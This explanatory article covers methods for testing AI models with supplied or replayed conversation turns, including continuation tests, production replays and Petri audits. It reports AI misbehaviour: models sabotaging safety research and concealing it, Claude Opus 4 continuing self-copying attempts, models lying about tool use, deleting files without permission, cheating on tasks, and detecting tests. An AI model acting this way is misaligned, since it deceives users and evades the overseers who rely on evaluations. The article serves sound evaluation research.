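But a good score can have several causes. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 92% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 76%. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer models may be better at returning to good behaviour, at recognising that the earlier actions were wrong, or at noticing that text was supplied or that they are in a test. The test is meant to measure only the first of these. Haiku is smaller than Sonnet but newer, so Wang and colleagues doubt that a better understanding of the earlier actions fully explains the difference.

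Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), its report on pre-release testing, describes a similar test by an outside partner in which models worked as AI research assistants. Mythos Preview never sabotaged the research when it started from scratch. When the history already contained small acts of sabotage, an early version of the model continued them in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6.

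In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output did not match its reasoning, which suggests concealment. The figures for the other two models were 5% and 8%. Anthropic was disappointed by the result but considers the weakness fairly narrow. It also says the test is not a direct proxy for behaviour in deployment, because a model there would first have to start the sabotage itself.

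### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's production evaluations start from ordinary conversations instead of staged misconduct. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (Williams, Raymond and Carroll, December 2025) described them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well replaying such conversations predicts a new model's behaviour after release.

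The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. For each forecast, they picked user messages at random from conversations with the previous model, deleted everything after each message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they applied the same checks to its real conversations.

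The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, based on conversations with GPT-5.2. The team finalized them after the release but before looking at the actual rates. All numbers are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
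| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for that model. A replay would still have revealed the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted 7. But the replays failed a harder, preregistered test. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate on average than assuming it would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour had changed a lot, which is where developers most need a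 forecast.

Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to see how much the source of the history mattered. Switching from GPT-5.4's conversations to GPT-5.2's changed the measured rates by at most a factor of about 2.5. The biggest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service, which also seem to explain most of the miss on calculator hacking.

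So using earlier turns written by another model mattered less than one might expect. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and the result may not hold for turns from another company's model. The two sets of conversations also came from different weeks and different users, so the factor of 2.5 isn't purely an effect of authorship.

The replays also looked realistic to GPT-5.2. When the researchers asked it to classify conversations as real use or a test, it labeled 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of traditional safety and capability tests. However, these replays used GPT-5.2's own conversations, so the result doesn't show whether it would have labeled more of them as tests if they had contained another model's turns.

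Tool use makes replay harder, because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems and the files it needs may have changed. For internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tool results. With only the basic simulator, a judge comparing a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original conversation, the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only network access.

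Researchers outside OpenAI can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, but they are still useful as rough estimates. A random sample of a million conversations is unlikely to contain a failure that happens once in ten million, so researchers also stage misconduct or search for it.

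To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic replayed real coding sessions in which Claude had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and cut each session just before that action. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview then each wrote the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive regardless of which of the two models had produced the original session, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which one had.

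Authorship may not be the only reason. Sessions in which Opus 4.6 went wrong are likely to be ones it handles badly, which puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic acknowledges a related bias in its wider audit, which would make a new model look safer than it is if it behaved just as badly but in different situations.

### Auditors that edit the conversation

In the third design, a model controls the test. In Petri, an open-source tool, an auditor model tests a target model. Anthropic created Petri, and Meridian Labs now develops it with the UK AI Security Institute. The auditor receives a short description of a scenario, writes the system prompt and user messages, and makes up the tool results. A third model scores the transcript.

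Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives the example of an auditor playing a user at the start of a manic episode who wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night. If the target urges caution, the auditor can roll the conversation back and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip instead. The target's input then no longer includes its first reply, but the auditor still has the whole exchange and can use it to plan the next attempt.

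Petri's auditor could originally write text for the target too. Anthropic's page on the tool lists prefilling among the auditor's actions, and an early tutorial, *First audit*, recommends trying different prefills where the target hesitated or refused. In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, prefilling is now off by default because many leading models no longer allow it, while rollback remains on.

Rollback keeps the target's text on-policy, since the target wrote every assistant turn that remains, but it complicates measuring how often the target misbehaves. Suppose a target misbehaves in 10% of branches and the auditor always runs five independent branches. The chance that it misbehaves in at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports whether a behaviour occurred in the last branch, whether it occurred in any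 branch, and its average rate over all branches. A report that gives only one of these figures should state which, because the same model could score 10% or 41%.

Anthropic's internal auditor can still supply assistant turns. One of its measures, "full-turn prefill susceptibility", scores how badly a model behaves after the auditor has inserted complete harmful turns in the model's name. These turns are not prefills in the narrow sense. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Opus 5 but less so than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The score partly reflects situations that customers can't create, because some of the audits also inserted text into the model's reasoning.

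The same audit rarely starts from real sessions. Anthropic says it limits this because the audit could become too focused on one situation, and because one model's transcripts are unlike those a new model would produce.

### What a continuation rate can hide

Suppose a model disowns 60% of the supplied histories and continues the misconduct in 1% of those. It accepts the other 40% as its own and continues in 10% of them. (These numbers are invented.) If $d$ is the share it disowns, and $c_d$ and $c_a$ are the continuation rates for disowned and accepted histories, the test reports

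$$R = d\,c_d + (1-d)\,c_a = 0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.046$$

A reader who sees only the 4.6% could underestimate by more than half how likely the model is to continue its own misconduct. Ignoring the disowned histories and reporting 10% may seem to correct this.

That correction assumes that the model would have continued the disowned histories as often as the accepted ones if it had taken them for its own. It also assumes that the model treats an accepted history as it would treat one it had actually written. If $u$ is the unknown rate at which the model would have continued the disowned histories had it accepted them, the rate over all histories would be $0.6u + 0.04$.

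| Unknown rate for the disowned histories ($u$) | Rate over all histories |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 2% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 22% |

A low $u$ is plausible if the model mostly disowns blatant misconduct that it would have refused to continue anyway. A high $u$ is possible if the model is best at spotting supplied text in work where it is most likely to misbehave, such as programming. The test alone can't show which row is right.

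The continuation test by Wang and colleagues asked about authorship after the model replied, so refusing may have led models to disown the history, rather than disowning it leading them to refuse. The gap between 1% and 10% could then appear even in a model that noticed nothing while it was acting. Asking about authorship first would avoid this problem but would make the model suspicious.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes a related point about tests in which a model only judges fixed answers: the results can differ from the risk in deployment if the model's own answers would be different. (Judges that rate saved examples have the same weakness.)

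### When supplied turns make a model look worse

Supplied turns can also lead a model to continue behavior it would never start on its own. According to *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself to another computer once it believed it had started one. Anthropic described this as the model deferring too much to a past instance of itself. Mythos Preview's rates of 12% and 7%, compared with no sabotage when it started fresh, may have a similar cause.

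A model that had really begun to sabotage its work would also have those earlier turns in its input, so their influence isn't an error in itself. But the rate of sabotage in deployment also depends on how often the model starts, so the continuation rate alone doesn't measure it. If the model starts in one session out of 10,000 and continues in 10% of those, it continues sabotage in one session out of 100,000.

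A long history can also take a model past points where it would have stopped. If a model has a 50% chance of stopping at each step, it will continue through five steps after only about 3% of its bad starts. A researcher who supplies all five steps puts the model in a situation it would rarely reach, even after a bad start.

The two errors work in opposite directions, so the model's rate could be higher or lower than 4.6% if it had written the earlier assistant turns itself.

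### Supplied and on-policy tests

In an on-policy test, the model writes all of its own turns, so there is no text from another source for it to notice. Souly and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 this way. The models worked as research assistants in a simulated version of Claude Code, and their tasks gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, such as work on reducing self-preservation in models. An automated grader flagged some cases as sabotage, but every case the researchers checked was a false alarm.

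A test that finds no failures can still miss rare ones. If a model shows no sabotage in 300 independent trials, the true rate could be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 at the same confidence level would take about 30,000 trials with no failures.

On-policy tests can also look like tests. With reasoning on, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. Supplying turns doesn't necessarily make a test more obvious. In the outside tests that Anthropic reports, Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in 12% of the sessions that started from scratch but 2.2% of the continuations. But a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Mythos Preview was right 74% of the time when asked to tell real use from material produced with the continuation test's software.

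There is a good case for keeping tests with supplied turns, because they are often the only practical way to see whether a model stops after something has gone wrong. Real conversations can also contain supplied turns, such as when a user switches models halfway through, and the tests closely resemble these conversations.

On-policy tests estimate how often a model starts to misbehave, and continuation tests show how it might act once it has started. A developer needs both results, and a low continuation rate isn't evidence that a model rarely starts. For common misbehaviour in ordinary chats, replays of recent conversations are better than either, because researchers can compare the forecasts with what happens after release.

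### Designing a test with supplied turns

1. Use text from the model under test. The best source is real sessions in which that model misbehaved. If there are too few, the model can write the history in a separate request, with some of its own answers to imitate, which made supplied opinions much harder for Claude models to detect. Each new model needs new histories. If only other models' text is available, researchers should use at least two sources and report the results for each, since Anthropic's test on destructive actions gave very different gaps.

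2. Match the format of a real session. Researchers should compare the raw requests, because hidden tags and other traces of the software can reveal that a turn is foreign. Missing reasoning is harder to fix. Newer Claude models normally receive their reasoning from earlier turns, but outside researchers can't write it for them, so a supplied history contains actions without the reasoning that would have come before them.

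3. Include untampered controls, which are the model's own histories, saved and reloaded with the same software. OpenAI's replay of GPT-5.4 on its own conversations was a control of this kind, and it showed that the software caused more of the largest errors than the change of history did. Where a model has produced no misconduct to replay, its harmless sessions can at least show how often it disowns its own work.

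4. Report detection and resistance separately, along with the continuation rates for disowned and accepted histories. It is better to ask about authorship in a second copy of the conversation, cut at the same point. The question then can't influence the model's next action, and that action can't influence the answer.

5. Use the template, system prompt and tools that the model has in deployment, and keep the same record of them as for a benchmark. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The audits' score for realism, which measures how hard they are to distinguish from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, so in this case the less realistic audits had not been misleading about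 cheating.
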